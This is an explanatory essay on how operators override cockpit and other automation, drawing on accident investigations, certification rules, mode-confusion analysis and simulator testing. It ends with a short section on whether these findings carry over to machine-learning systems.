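Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who wrote one of the best-known philosophies of cockpit automation, wanted automation to be a tool that helps pilots "without compromising human authority" (*Human-centered aircraft automation*, 1991). In a later version of his principles, quoted in *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011), he argues that people must be in command because they are responsible for the outcome. To command a system, they have to take part in its work, know what it is doing and be able to monitor it, so its behaviour has to be predictable. In a text reposted as *issues concerning human centered* (2017), he adds that the machine should monitor the person too, and that each needs information about the other's intent.

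US law is more specific. 14 CFR 25.672, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems*, covers automatic systems that an airliner needs to meet the handling rules. If such a system fails, pilots must be able to counter the failure initially without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching off the system or its failed part, or by moving the flight controls "in the normal sense", for instance by pulling back to raise the nose. Pilots must also get a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if they didn't know about it. The wording dates from 1970, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would handle MCAS closely resemble it.

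The word "initially" leaves a large gap in the rule. The captain of Lion Air 610 repeatedly countered MCAS, and the aircraft still crashed. The rule also lets an airliner's designer choose between the two ways, while the Code of Federal Regulations requires both for helicopters.

Taken together, the principles and the rule suggest five properties of a usable override. Neither Billings nor the regulators present them as a list.

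- *The operator can find it.* Being in command means little to a crew who don't know which switch to use.
- *It works with the natural reaction.* A pilot whose nose is dropping will pull back before thinking about modes.
- *It stays in force.* The automation doesn't resume until the operator wants it to.
- *The operator can tell whether it has worked.* Otherwise the operator may stop too early or keep trying other things.
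- *The operator knows its side effects.* The 737 MAX's cutout switches, for example, stopped MCAS but also removed the pilots' electric trim.

### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), identified 12 contributing factors, several of which concern the autopilot's override. The commission's analysis gives this sequence:

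1. The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path.
2. Thirteen seconds later one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably hoping to get back to that path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots tried to climb.
3. The captain told the first officer to push the control wheel forward. His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, in the nose-down direction. The autopilot responded by moving the whole horizontal stabilizer in the nose-up direction, and it reached its limit in about 20 seconds.
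4. The first officer disconnected the autopilots after half a minute, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain.
5. The aircraft slowed, and a stall protection called alpha floor automatically increased the thrust. With the stabilizer at its limit, this pushed the nose up further.
6. The captain took over, tried to land and then tried to climb away. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled.

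Pushing the wheel was the natural reaction, and the override failed in an unusually dangerous way because pushing worked at first. Above a certain force, the autopilot's motor disconnected from the elevators and let the pilot move them, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the autopilot's input gradually overcame the pilot's. An override that did nothing might have been safer, because the first officer would have had an immediate reason to disconnect the autopilot.

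The override also would not have lasted, because the motor reconnected to the elevators if the pilot relaxed his push. Billings's point about intent applies here too. A pilot who pushes hard for half a minute plainly wants to descend, but the autopilot compensated for the push as it might for a gust of wind.

The crew had few signs that the override was only partial. The first officer pressed his trim switch three times, but it did nothing while the autopilot was on. The cockpit was dark, and the stabilizer's position indicator and turning trim wheels were outside the pilots' normal view. Airbus had originally included a warning sound for stabilizer movement in automatic flight. British regulators asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, and in response Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was flying.

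Leaving go-around mode was also difficult. The crew probably tried to select land mode directly, but they first had to select another mode for height and another for direction. If they had chosen only a new height mode, the words "GO AROUND" would have disappeared from the display although part of the function remained active. A pilot could reasonably have taken that as confirmation that go-around mode was off.

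The manual warned that pushing against the autopilot could put the stabilizer badly out of position, but it also described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behavior. The commission thought pilots might read the manual as both recommending and prohibiting the override. The captain may also have expected the A300 to respond like the Boeing 747s he had flown.

The older US autopilot rule, in FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots be able to disengage an autopilot quickly and positively. The Nagoya crew could do that, but it wasn't enough, because disconnecting the autopilot did not undo the changes it had already made to the stabilizer. The current rule, adopted in 2006, also requires that overriding an autopilot by force not create a hazard.

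Airbus had developed a fix before the crash, after similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. The change disconnects the autopilot when a pilot applies more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended it in June 1993 but did not make it mandatory. China Airlines planned to install it the next time the flight computers needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. The commission concluded that the change would have prevented the dangerous stabilizer position. The crew could still have recovered without it by trimming the nose down promptly after disconnecting the autopilot, but they didn't know they needed to.

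### Qantas 72: a stick that did nothing for two seconds

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011). Most people who weren't wearing seat belts hit the ceiling.

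One of the aircraft's three air-data units had begun sending brief false readings, including an angle of attack of about 50 degrees when the true value was about 2. The flight computers could normally filter out such a spike by ignoring any reading that differed too much from the others and using a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike arriving just as that period ended could get through. When one did, the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

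The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick. The ATSB found that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it fell 150 feet. The false command lasted slightly less than two seconds, so the stick began to work only after the command had ended. Although the captain reacted correctly, he did not override anything. He later told AIN (2017) that he had pulled the stick almost to its stop, but the flight recorder shows a moderate pull.

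The nose dropped again two minutes and 41 seconds after the first drop. The captain pulled back, and again nothing happened for at least two seconds. Between the two drops, the crew had followed the instructions on their warning display by changing the source of one type of data and restarting a flight computer, but neither action removed the bad angle-of-attack readings. The real override was a switch for the faulty unit's air data, and none of the instructions mentioned it. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding while the crew tried to fix the problem.

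Three seconds after the second drop began, the flight control system automatically switched to a simpler set of rules without the normal protections. That probably explains why there was no third drop, even though the false readings continued. The crew misread this change too, because they saw that the automatic trim had stopped and thought the system had switched to an even simpler set of rules.

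Airbus needed three attempts to write a good procedure for switching off a faulty unit. The first procedure, issued eight days after the accident, told crews to press two buttons. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) reports that Airbus added a step in December for when the "OFF" lights did not come on. After another Qantas A330 had the same fault later that month, Airbus told crews to turn a separate selector off every time. A pilot who had pressed the buttons could not always be sure that the other systems had stopped using the bad data. Airbus later redesigned the software to detect and reject such a unit for the rest of the flight, so the correction no longer depends on the crew finding the faulty unit.

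### Lufthansa 1829: a protection with no obvious off switch

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. The German accident investigation bureau's *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) explains how this led to a dive.

The A321's stall protection has two angle-of-attack thresholds. At the lower one, it replaces the pilot's ordinary control of the nose. The upper one is the highest angle the pilot can demand, even with the stick fully back. Both thresholds fall as the aircraft flies faster. The sensors had frozen at about 4.5 degrees, which was harmless at the time. By Mach 0.675, the lower threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose. That should have reduced the measured angle, but the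 frozen sensors couldn't move, so the nose kept going down. MCAS had the same weakness when its sensor stuck on a high reading.

While the protection is active, the position of the stick sets a target angle between the two thresholds. If the target rises evenly as the pilot pulls back, which is a simplification, then

*target angle = lower threshold + s × (upper threshold − lower threshold)*

where *s* is 0 with the stick released and 1 with it fully back. The nose stops dropping only if the target is at least as high as the frozen reading. When the dive began, the thresholds were 4.2 and 5.8 degrees, so the pilot needed an *s* of 0.3 ÷ 1.6, or about a fifth of full travel. As the aircraft sped up, both thresholds fell and the pilot had to pull further. At a high enough speed, the upper threshold would fall below 4.5 degrees, and even a full pull would not stop the descent. Airbus warned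 airlines of this possibility a month later.

The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, but he had to keep pulling to stay level. The natural reaction barely worked. It probably met the US rule's standard of *initial* counteraction, but a pilot could hardly rely on it as an override for the rest of a flight.

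The crew found no procedure in their handbook. They restarted two computers without success and messaged the airline's technicians, who suggested switching off the third air-data unit, the only one with a working sensor. This made no difference, because the flight computers had already rejected that unit when its readings differed from those of the two units with frozen sensors. The technicians then worked out which sensors had frozen and suggested switching off the second unit. When the crew did so, 55 minutes after the dive began, the protection ended and the captain could stop pulling.

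The override was hard to find, because a crew would be unlikely to guess that they could stop the aircraft diving by turning off one of its instruments. It had every other property on the list. It lasted until landing, and the crew could feel at once that it had worked. They also knew its main side effect, because the technicians had told them that the flight controls would change to a mode with fewer protections, and they spent the remaining hour getting used to that mode.

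In December 2014, Airbus told pilots to respond to this failure by switching off two of the three air-data units. European regulators made this procedure mandatory the next day. EASA's *Angle of Attack Sensors* (2015) later covered replacing the sensors.

### Hard and soft protection

The Lufthansa aircraft had hard envelope protection, which sets limits the pilot cannot exceed with the normal controls. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, where computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, the software normally also limits bank to 67 degrees and load to 2.5 g (two and a half times the aircraft's weight). Boeing chose soft protection for the 777. The control column gets heavier as the aircraft slows toward a stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit.

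The main practical argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot doesn't have to be precise. To avoid a mountain, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and get nearly the best climb the aircraft can manage without stalling. A pilot with soft protection has to pull hard enough to climb but not so hard that the aircraft stalls. Hard limits also protect against mistakes that nobody has noticed. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* describes an Air France A321 that became too slow while approaching Paris in 2012. The stall protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged. Air France 447 had lost this protection when it stalled.

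Supporters of soft limits reply that a designer can't foresee every emergency. The China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985 pulled about 5 g during its recovery, twice what Airbus's software would allow, and landed safely despite being damaged. The case is weaker evidence for soft limits than it seems, because the aircraft levelled off with about 9,500 feet to spare, so a gentler recovery might also have worked. A hard limit on bank might also have prevented the dive.

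The problem with soft protection is that people push through resistance without asking what it means. The first officer at Nagoya felt what the commission called an abnormally strong force on the wheel, but did not mention it to the captain until after he had disconnected the autopilots. A heavier column might not have stopped the Air France 447 co-pilot either, since he kept pulling despite the stall warning.

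Billings's argument for human authority is partly moral. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls him saying that you cannot hold air traffic controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority. This justifies not blaming the Qantas captain for the two seconds in which his stick did nothing, but it is a poor reason to remove a limit that saves lives. Passengers would presumably prefer whichever arrangement leads to fewer crashes, and if the software has final authority, its maker can take responsibility for what happens at the limit.

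### Automation that takes over from fighter pilots

Fighter aircraft provide some of the clearest evidence for letting automation overrule a person. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the dive. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

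Some of these rescues are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. The pilot can still override Auto GCAS from the control stick. Its designers put doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, so it waits until the last moment to act.

Auto GCAS is therefore good evidence that automation should sometimes act without asking permission, but not that the pilot should be unable to stop it. An unconscious pilot can't misuse an override, although a disoriented one could use it to cancel a correct recovery. Airliners also differ from fighters in that they have two pilots who rarely black out, and they deliberately fly close to the ground every time they land.

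### Can accident records settle the argument?

A hard limit is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. The harm it causes is easier to count than the harm it prevents. The Qantas accident, in which nobody died, was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours where that software flaw changed an aircraft's path. But this rate covers only one flaw, and the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight exposed another.

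The harm that hard limits prevent leaves much less evidence. A pilot who pulls too hard, reaches the limit and lands safely may never report it. Airlines could search their flight recordings for such events, but they would still have to guess how many of those pilots would have crashed with soft protection. Comparing Airbus's accident rate with Boeing's would not be much better, because accidents involving these limits are rare and the two companies' aircraft also differ in age, routes, pilot training and many other cockpit features.

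A simulator experiment could answer part of the question. Pilots would face the same unexpected emergencies, some with incorrect sensor readings, under either hard or soft limits. The experiment would show which design leads to more recoveries in those emergencies, but not how often each emergency happens in service.

Crews can also come to rely on a protection that isn't there. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 stalled and crashed near Perpignan, France, during low-speed checks after maintenance, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots of aircraft with hard protection must still be able to recognise a stall and recover from it.

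On present evidence, it seems reasonable to keep hard limits but give pilots a direct way to remove them when the sensors are wrong. A single, clearly labelled control would have saved the Lufthansa crew most of their 55 minutes. But a crew might also use it to remove a protection that is working correctly, particularly if they mistake a real stall for a false warning. Pilots would need to check an independent source first. The Lufthansa crew did this by comparing their nose angle and engine power with the handbook values, which confirmed that the airspeed reading was right.

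## How can a maker check that operators will be able to override?

A maker can check in two main ways that operators will be able to use an override before anyone depends on it. Engineers can use software to compare the machine's rules with what operators probably believe about them, covering every situation the rules allow. They can also put operators in a simulator, create a failure and watch what they do. Software can find mismatches that a simulator session would probably never reach, but someone has to guess what the operators believe. A simulator trial tests real operators, but only a few of them in a few situations.

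### Running the machine and the mental model side by side

Engineers often describe a system's modes as a state machine, a list of the system's possible states and the events that move it between them. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani add a second state machine for the operator's mental model, which they write from the display, the manual and the training. They then run the two together. Each event moves the system to its next state, and if the operator can see the event, it moves the model too. A computer can check every pair of states that arises this way for disagreements.

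The two don't have to match in every detail. The analyst first decides which modes the operator must tell apart to do the task, and ignores the other differences. The remaining disagreements come in several kinds:

- In an *error state*, the model has the machine in one mode when it is really in another.
- In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a change that the operator will see but that the model doesn't contain.
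- In a *restricting state*, a term from the two researchers' related work, the operator can trigger a change that the model doesn't contain.

An operator's mental model can also include a change that the machine won't make. For example, six of the 737-300 pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel approach mode.

### A cruise control that fails the check

A hypothetical cruise control with four states is small enough to check by hand. It uses features of the Kia and the Mazda from the first section. A lamp is lit whenever the system is on, and the set speed appears beside the lamp only while the system is holding that speed.

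| Machine state | Display | If the driver brakes | If the driver presses "resume" | If the car falls below 13 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Dark | No change | No change | No change |
| Ready (on, no speed stored) | Lamp | No change | No change | No change |
| Holding | Lamp and number | Cancelled | No change | Ready |
| Cancelled (on, old speed stored) | Lamp | No change | Holding | Ready |

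The main switch turns the system on, which puts it in Ready, or turns it off from any state. The "set" button starts Holding from Ready or Cancelled. Suppose the driver knows all of this except the last column, which shows that the car erases the stored speed when it is moving slower than 13 mph.

1. The driver switches the system on and sets 65 mph. The machine and the model are both in Holding.
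2. The driver brakes for traffic, and both move to Cancelled.
3. The traffic slows to walking pace. The machine moves to Ready, but the display doesn't change, so the model stays in Cancelled.
4. The road clears. The driver presses "resume", expecting to return to 65 mph, and nothing happens.

The pair in step 3 fails, with the machine in Ready and the model in Cancelled. This is a fairly harmless error state. The reverse, with the machine in Cancelled and the model in Ready, is more dangerous. A driver who thinks the car dropped below 13 mph when it only slowed to 15 will believe that no speed is stored, and accidentally pressing "resume" will send the car toward 65 mph.

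The same car has a blocking state. If it slows below 13 mph on a steep hill while set to hold its speed, the number disappears although the driver has touched nothing, and the driver's model does not explain why.

Telling the driver about the 13 mph limit would fix the blocking state but only partly fix the error state. The lamp looks the same in Ready and Cancelled, so the driver cannot predict from the lamp alone what "resume" will do. The driver would also have to watch the speedometer in slow traffic and remember the lowest reading.

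Showing the stored speed in grey on the display while the system is in Cancelled fixes the design. All four states then look different, and the grey number disappears when the car erases the speed. The manual still needs a sentence explaining why a number might disappear. With both changes, the model matches the machine in every pair of states that can arise.

This applies the condition from the first section, *T′(P(w)) = P(M(w))*, to every state the system can reach rather than to a single moment. It also separates two kinds of fault that look alike after an accident. If some rule would let the operator predict the machine from the existing display, the maker can teach that rule; otherwise, the maker has to change the display or the machine.

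Heymann and Degani's example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal modes grouped into three gears. Shifting up from low gear normally leads to medium, but from one of the internal modes it leads straight to high. A driver who sees only the gear can't predict which will happen. Splitting "low" into two labels solves the problem without displaying all eight modes.

They then developed a procedure that works out the simplest display and manual that are still correct. It gives designers a minimum to start from, which is useful given the experiments in which extra information stopped helping. However, the procedure covers only what the operator needs to know to follow the modes, not how big the grey number should be or whether a busy driver will look at it.

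### Checking an autopilot

Larger systems have too many pairs to check by hand. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used model checking, a technique that chip designers rely on. A program tries events in every possible order until it finds a violation of a stated condition or runs out of new states.

Rushby applied it to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot to stop there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched by itself to a capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This also disarmed the instruction to stop at 5,000 feet, since the capture mode now handled it. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. The autopilot left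 the capture mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed that altitude. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The only sign that the aircraft was vulnerable was that a small window on the mode display went blank. The autopilot rules that Sherry and colleagues wanted to teach pilots include this trap.

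Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its current mode and whether the pilot had armed the altitude limit. In the pilot's simpler model, a limit the pilot sets stays in force until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

It was also useful for testing repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same incident by hand and suggested a fix that kept the limit armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added this fix to his description, the program found that pressing the altitude-hold button would now cancel the limit without the pilot expecting it. After he corrected that, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the limit when the aircraft had already begun to level off, the aircraft would continue to do so.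 After one more change, the program found no mismatch in any of the seven remaining states. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their fix might conflict with other goals, but they had not reported the altitude-hold problem.

Rushby then made his imaginary pilot forgetful by letting the pilot's belief about the limit flip at any time, which produced many mismatches. He added a light that shows whether the limit is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The program then found no action whose result would surprise the pilot. That is a fairly good argument for the light, but the 747-400 eye-tracking study found that real pilots don't check so reliably.

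### What this kind of check can miss

Rushby says he had "no idea" whether his description matched the real autopilot, because he wanted only to explain the method. A maker could work from the actual software. The operator's mental model is harder to describe because nobody can inspect it. Rushby suggests starting from the training materials, or from the simplifications that Denis Javaux and Peter Polson think people make when they leave out the parts of a system they rarely use. If the check finds no problems, that means only that the machine will not surprise an operator whose mental model matches the one the analysts assumed.

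It is better for analysts to ask operators how they think the system works than to guess. For example, the knowledge probes in the 737-300 experiment suggested that many pilots expected the thrust levers to stay where they had set them during a low-speed aborted takeoff. Analysts could easily write that belief as a state machine, then use a program to look for every other situation in which it causes trouble.

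The number of states is another limit. Each yes-or-no setting doubles it, so 30 such settings allow more than a billion combinations, and a quantity such as altitude can take unlimited values. Rushby notes that programs could already routinely search tens of millions of states when he wrote, and that analysts can simplify greatly. His description includes only whether the aircraft is near its target altitude or has reached it, not the altitude itself. Simplifying can produce false alarms, because the program may try sequences that no real aircraft could fly, but an analyst can usually recognise these and add the missing detail.

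The comparison also leaves out most of what goes on in an operator's head, including attention and the effort of recalling the right rule. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the comparison with simulations of pilots and automation. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) adds estimates of how likely people are to make errors, so an analyst can work out how probable a bad outcome is as well as whether it is possible.

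A check of this kind would probably have flagged MCAS. A pilot whose model includes the older 737s' rule that pulling back stops nose-down trim would expect the trim to stop, but if a sensor stuck on a high reading, the machine would keep trimming. For a pilot who had never heard of MCAS, its return five seconds later would be a blocking state, because the pilot could see the trim wheels turning without knowing why.

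It is less clear that Boeing would have changed the design as a result. Its engineers already knew about repeated activations, and they couldn't have used a comparison of two state machines to predict how badly pilots would cope.

### Testing the whole failure with real crews

Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left out the warnings that come with a failed sensor. A better test simulates the sensor failure with all its effects, so that pilots have to pick out the important symptom from the others, as they would in flight.

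The NTSB argued in 2019 that this gap could affect much more than one test. A maker's severity rating for a failure determines how reliable the equipment must be, what procedures pilots get and what training they need. If the rating assumes that pilots will respond correctly, and nobody has tested their response to the failure with all its alerts, all of those decisions may be wrong. FAA guidance did let makers assume a correct response, but partly on the basis that they had shown their controls and warnings were designed to minimise errors.

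The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. By 2019, the board thought that better methods probably existed but that makers still didn't commonly use them in certification.

The experiments in earlier sections suggest that a convincing trial would use ordinary airline pilots rather than the maker's test pilots. The crews shouldn't know what is coming, since pilots follow a stall recovery procedure better when they expect the stall. The maker should decide beforehand what counts as success. It should record separately when the crew noticed the problem, understood it, decided what to do and acted, because each delay has a different remedy. It should look at the slowest crews as well as the average.

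Even a good trial is likely to be too small to show that failures to respond are rare. If 20 crews take part and all succeed, the true share of crews who would fail could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 successful crews, the limit falls to about 3%. To show that fewer than one crew in a thousand would fail, a maker would need to test about 3,000 crews with no failures, and no maker is likely to arrange a trial that large.

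A simulator trial is therefore good at exposing common problems, but it is weak evidence that a design is safe if one missed response would destroy the aircraft. In that case, the maker should limit what the automation can do when the crew fails to respond correctly.

### Freezing the simulator to ask questions

A crew may succeed by luck or fail despite understanding the situation perfectly, so a trial's outcome doesn't reliably show what the operators knew. To measure that knowledge, researchers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions at the three levels of situation awareness, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record.

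On an approach like Asiana 214's, the experimenter might freeze the simulator at 1,000 feet and ask the pilot what the airspeed is (level 1), what is controlling it (level 2), and what it will be in 20 seconds (level 3). A pilot who gets only the first right can read the display but doesn't know that the autothrottle is no longer controlling the speed.

How a flight ended can't affect pilots' answers in SAGAT, as it could if they were asked afterwards. But SAGAT tests what people can remember with the displays off, and a competent operator may not memorise a number that is always available at a glance. Endsley's own tests suggested that people could still report such information several minutes into a pause, and that pauses did not noticeably change how they performed. The Situation Present Assessment Method instead leaves the displays on and measures how long the operator takes to answer.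 However, a question can direct the operator's attention to something they had missed, so this method may improve the awareness it is supposed to test.

The questions a maker asks matter at least as much as the technique. They should cover the five items in the first section, especially how the system will respond to the operator's action, because ordinary questions about the situation tend to leave that out.

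### Is situation awareness a cause or a label?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another without explaining anything. For example, saying that a crew missed their falling airspeed because they had lost situation awareness is circular if the only evidence for the loss is that they missed the airspeed. They also thought that such claims were hard to disprove and that people applied them to too many different situations.

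Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They pointed out that researchers can check an operator's situation awareness against facts, such as the aircraft's actual speed and what it will do next, and so can score it separately from the operator's performance. They also argued that the concept helps diagnose errors. An operator who doesn't know what is happening may make the same mistake as one who knows but has too much to do, and they need different help.

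The objection is strong against accident reports but much weaker against SAGAT. An investigator who writes "loss of situation awareness" usually hasn't measured it, and would do better to say which fact the crew lacked and why. In a simulator trial, the experimenter measures awareness before the outcome, so the results can contradict the prediction that crews with low scores will do worse.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, tested this prediction. From 265 effect sizes, it found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This result supports Parasuraman and his colleagues more than their critics. There should be no association if the concept were empty, and an almost perfect one if situation awareness were just another name for performance, although imprecise measurement would also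 weaken the link.

The correlation between situation awareness and performance doesn't show that awareness causes good performance. Capable operators may be both more aware and better at the task, and an easy task could improve both awareness and performance. The same meta-analysis found that, of seven possible influences on situation awareness, task type was the most strongly associated with it, so a score from one task may not carry over to another. A good SAGAT score is encouraging, but it can't replace watching whether crews carry out the override.

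### What US rules ask makers to show

Since 2013, US airworthiness rules have required something close to what these methods test. Under 14 CFR 25.1302, a maker must show that trained pilots can safely do every task the cockpit equipment is intended for. Equipment behaviour that matters to the pilots' work must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must let them intervene in a way that suits the task. Pilots must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had, if safety depends on it. As far as practicable, the equipment must help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

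Whether equipment is "predictable" depends on what the pilot believes. Heymann and Degani's method offers a usable definition, under which equipment is predictable if a pilot who believes the manual and training never reaches an error state or a blocking state. The 777's autothrottle probably would not have met that standard on the approach to San Francisco.

A related rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to give pilots the information they need to identify a problem and decide what to do. Pilots must be able to understand the alerts easily, even when several go off at once. The 737 MAX didn't have to meet all of this rule because Boeing had derived the plane from an older aircraft. During the two fatal flights, the alerts showed the pilots several consequences of the failed sensor but not which action to take first.

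### What has changed since the 737 MAX crashes

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. In the first, it asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the failures on the 737 MAX for which it had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Boeing would have to consider every alert that could accompany those failures, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. In the second, the NTSB asked the FAA to require the same of the makers of all other US-certified airliners, and in the third, to tell foreign regulators.

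The fourth and fifth recommendations are that the FAA develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then write those methods into its rules and guidance. The last two are that it set design standards for diagnostic tools, then require the tools on airliners. These cockpit systems would help pilots pick out the most important failure when several alerts appear together.

The clearest progress is on the first recommendation. Before the MAX returned to service in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. These changes matter more than any better prediction of pilot behavior, because the aircraft no longer depends on the crew diagnosing the problem within a few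 minutes.

In December 2020, Congress passed the broader Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires makers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the pilots. This would have covered MCAS, although disclosing a function to the FAA doesn't by itself put it in the pilots' manual. The act also required the FAA to write rules requiring makers to consider realistic pilot response times when they significantly change an existing airliner.

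It also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Congress lifted this ban for the two remaining MAX models shortly before it would have stopped their certification. In return, Congress required the whole MAX fleet to have another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. The shutoff would have let pilots silence the stick shaker that ran throughout all three MCAS flights, but a crew could also use it to silence a true warning.

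In 2024 the U.S. Congress renewed several provisions of the 2020 act. It also added annual training for the makers' employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, as the FAA told a House committee. That August the FAA updated its general rules for safety assessments, mainly to address hidden failures and combinations of failures rather than how pilots respond.

There is little public sign that the FAA had finished acting on the NTSB's recommendations on testing methods and diagnostic tools by late 2026. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still listed the agency's progress on mandated regulatory changes as an issue Congress might want to examine. In June 2026, the FAA proposed a broad revision of its airliner standards. The changes that *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) describes include updates to the rules on emergency exits, lavatory fire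 protection and cabin layouts, but none covers how makers should test their assumptions about pilots. One proposed change would limit what pilots can do, by requiring propeller aircraft to have a means of preventing pilots from moving the power lever below flight idle in the air unless the aircraft is certified for it.

Political pressure in 2026 has mostly been for faster certification. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would shorten approval for new kinds of aircraft, such as electric ones that take off vertically. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for faster certification generally, citing long approval times and foreign competition.

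Comparing state machines would hardly slow a project down. Rushby found that once he had described a system, he could change the design and check it again in minutes. Trials with unprepared airline crews take much longer, so a maker in a hurry is more likely to cut them, even though only such trials could have exposed Boeing's worst misjudgement about MCAS.

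## Do the findings hold for machine-learning systems?

Most of the findings probably hold, but there is much less evidence than there is for cockpits. People who supervise machine-learning systems still have to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and they still confuse modes. The biggest difference is how much a maker can tell them beforehand. Engineers can list an autopilot's rules because they wrote them, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers to fit examples, and nobody writes the resulting rules down.

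### What a manual can no longer list

Sherry and colleagues could extract rules for pilots from an autopilot's software, but the makers of a learned system have no comparable code to work through. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that they have to test their own system to find out what it has learned. The paper proposes giving users "behavior descriptions", details of how the AI performs on particular groups of cases. For example, the maker of a program that examines skin photographs might warn doctors that it is often wrong about pictures taken in poor light. Such descriptions are useful but weaker than a list of modes, because they give the odds for a group of cases, not what the program will do with the next one, and they cover only the groups that somebody thought to test.

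A learned system's explanation of its own behavior is also less dependable than a conventional system's. A nuclear control panel can show that an interlock is blocking a pump because engineers connected the indicator to the interlock. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, with no guarantee that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

Machine-learning systems still have modes, because ordinary software surrounds the learned part. If a boat switches between automatic and manual steering, its maker can list and display those modes and check them with the state-machine method from the previous section, even if a neural network chooses the route.

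### Learning where an AI goes wrong

If users can't learn a system's rules, they may still learn when to distrust it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. The user's mental model is then a guess about which side of the boundary each case falls on. Users who guess wrongly either accept a bad recommendation or override a good one.

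The user and the AI may also have different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed medicine, while the AI has only the medical records. If the AI's errors depend on something the user can't see, they will look random however carefully the user watches.

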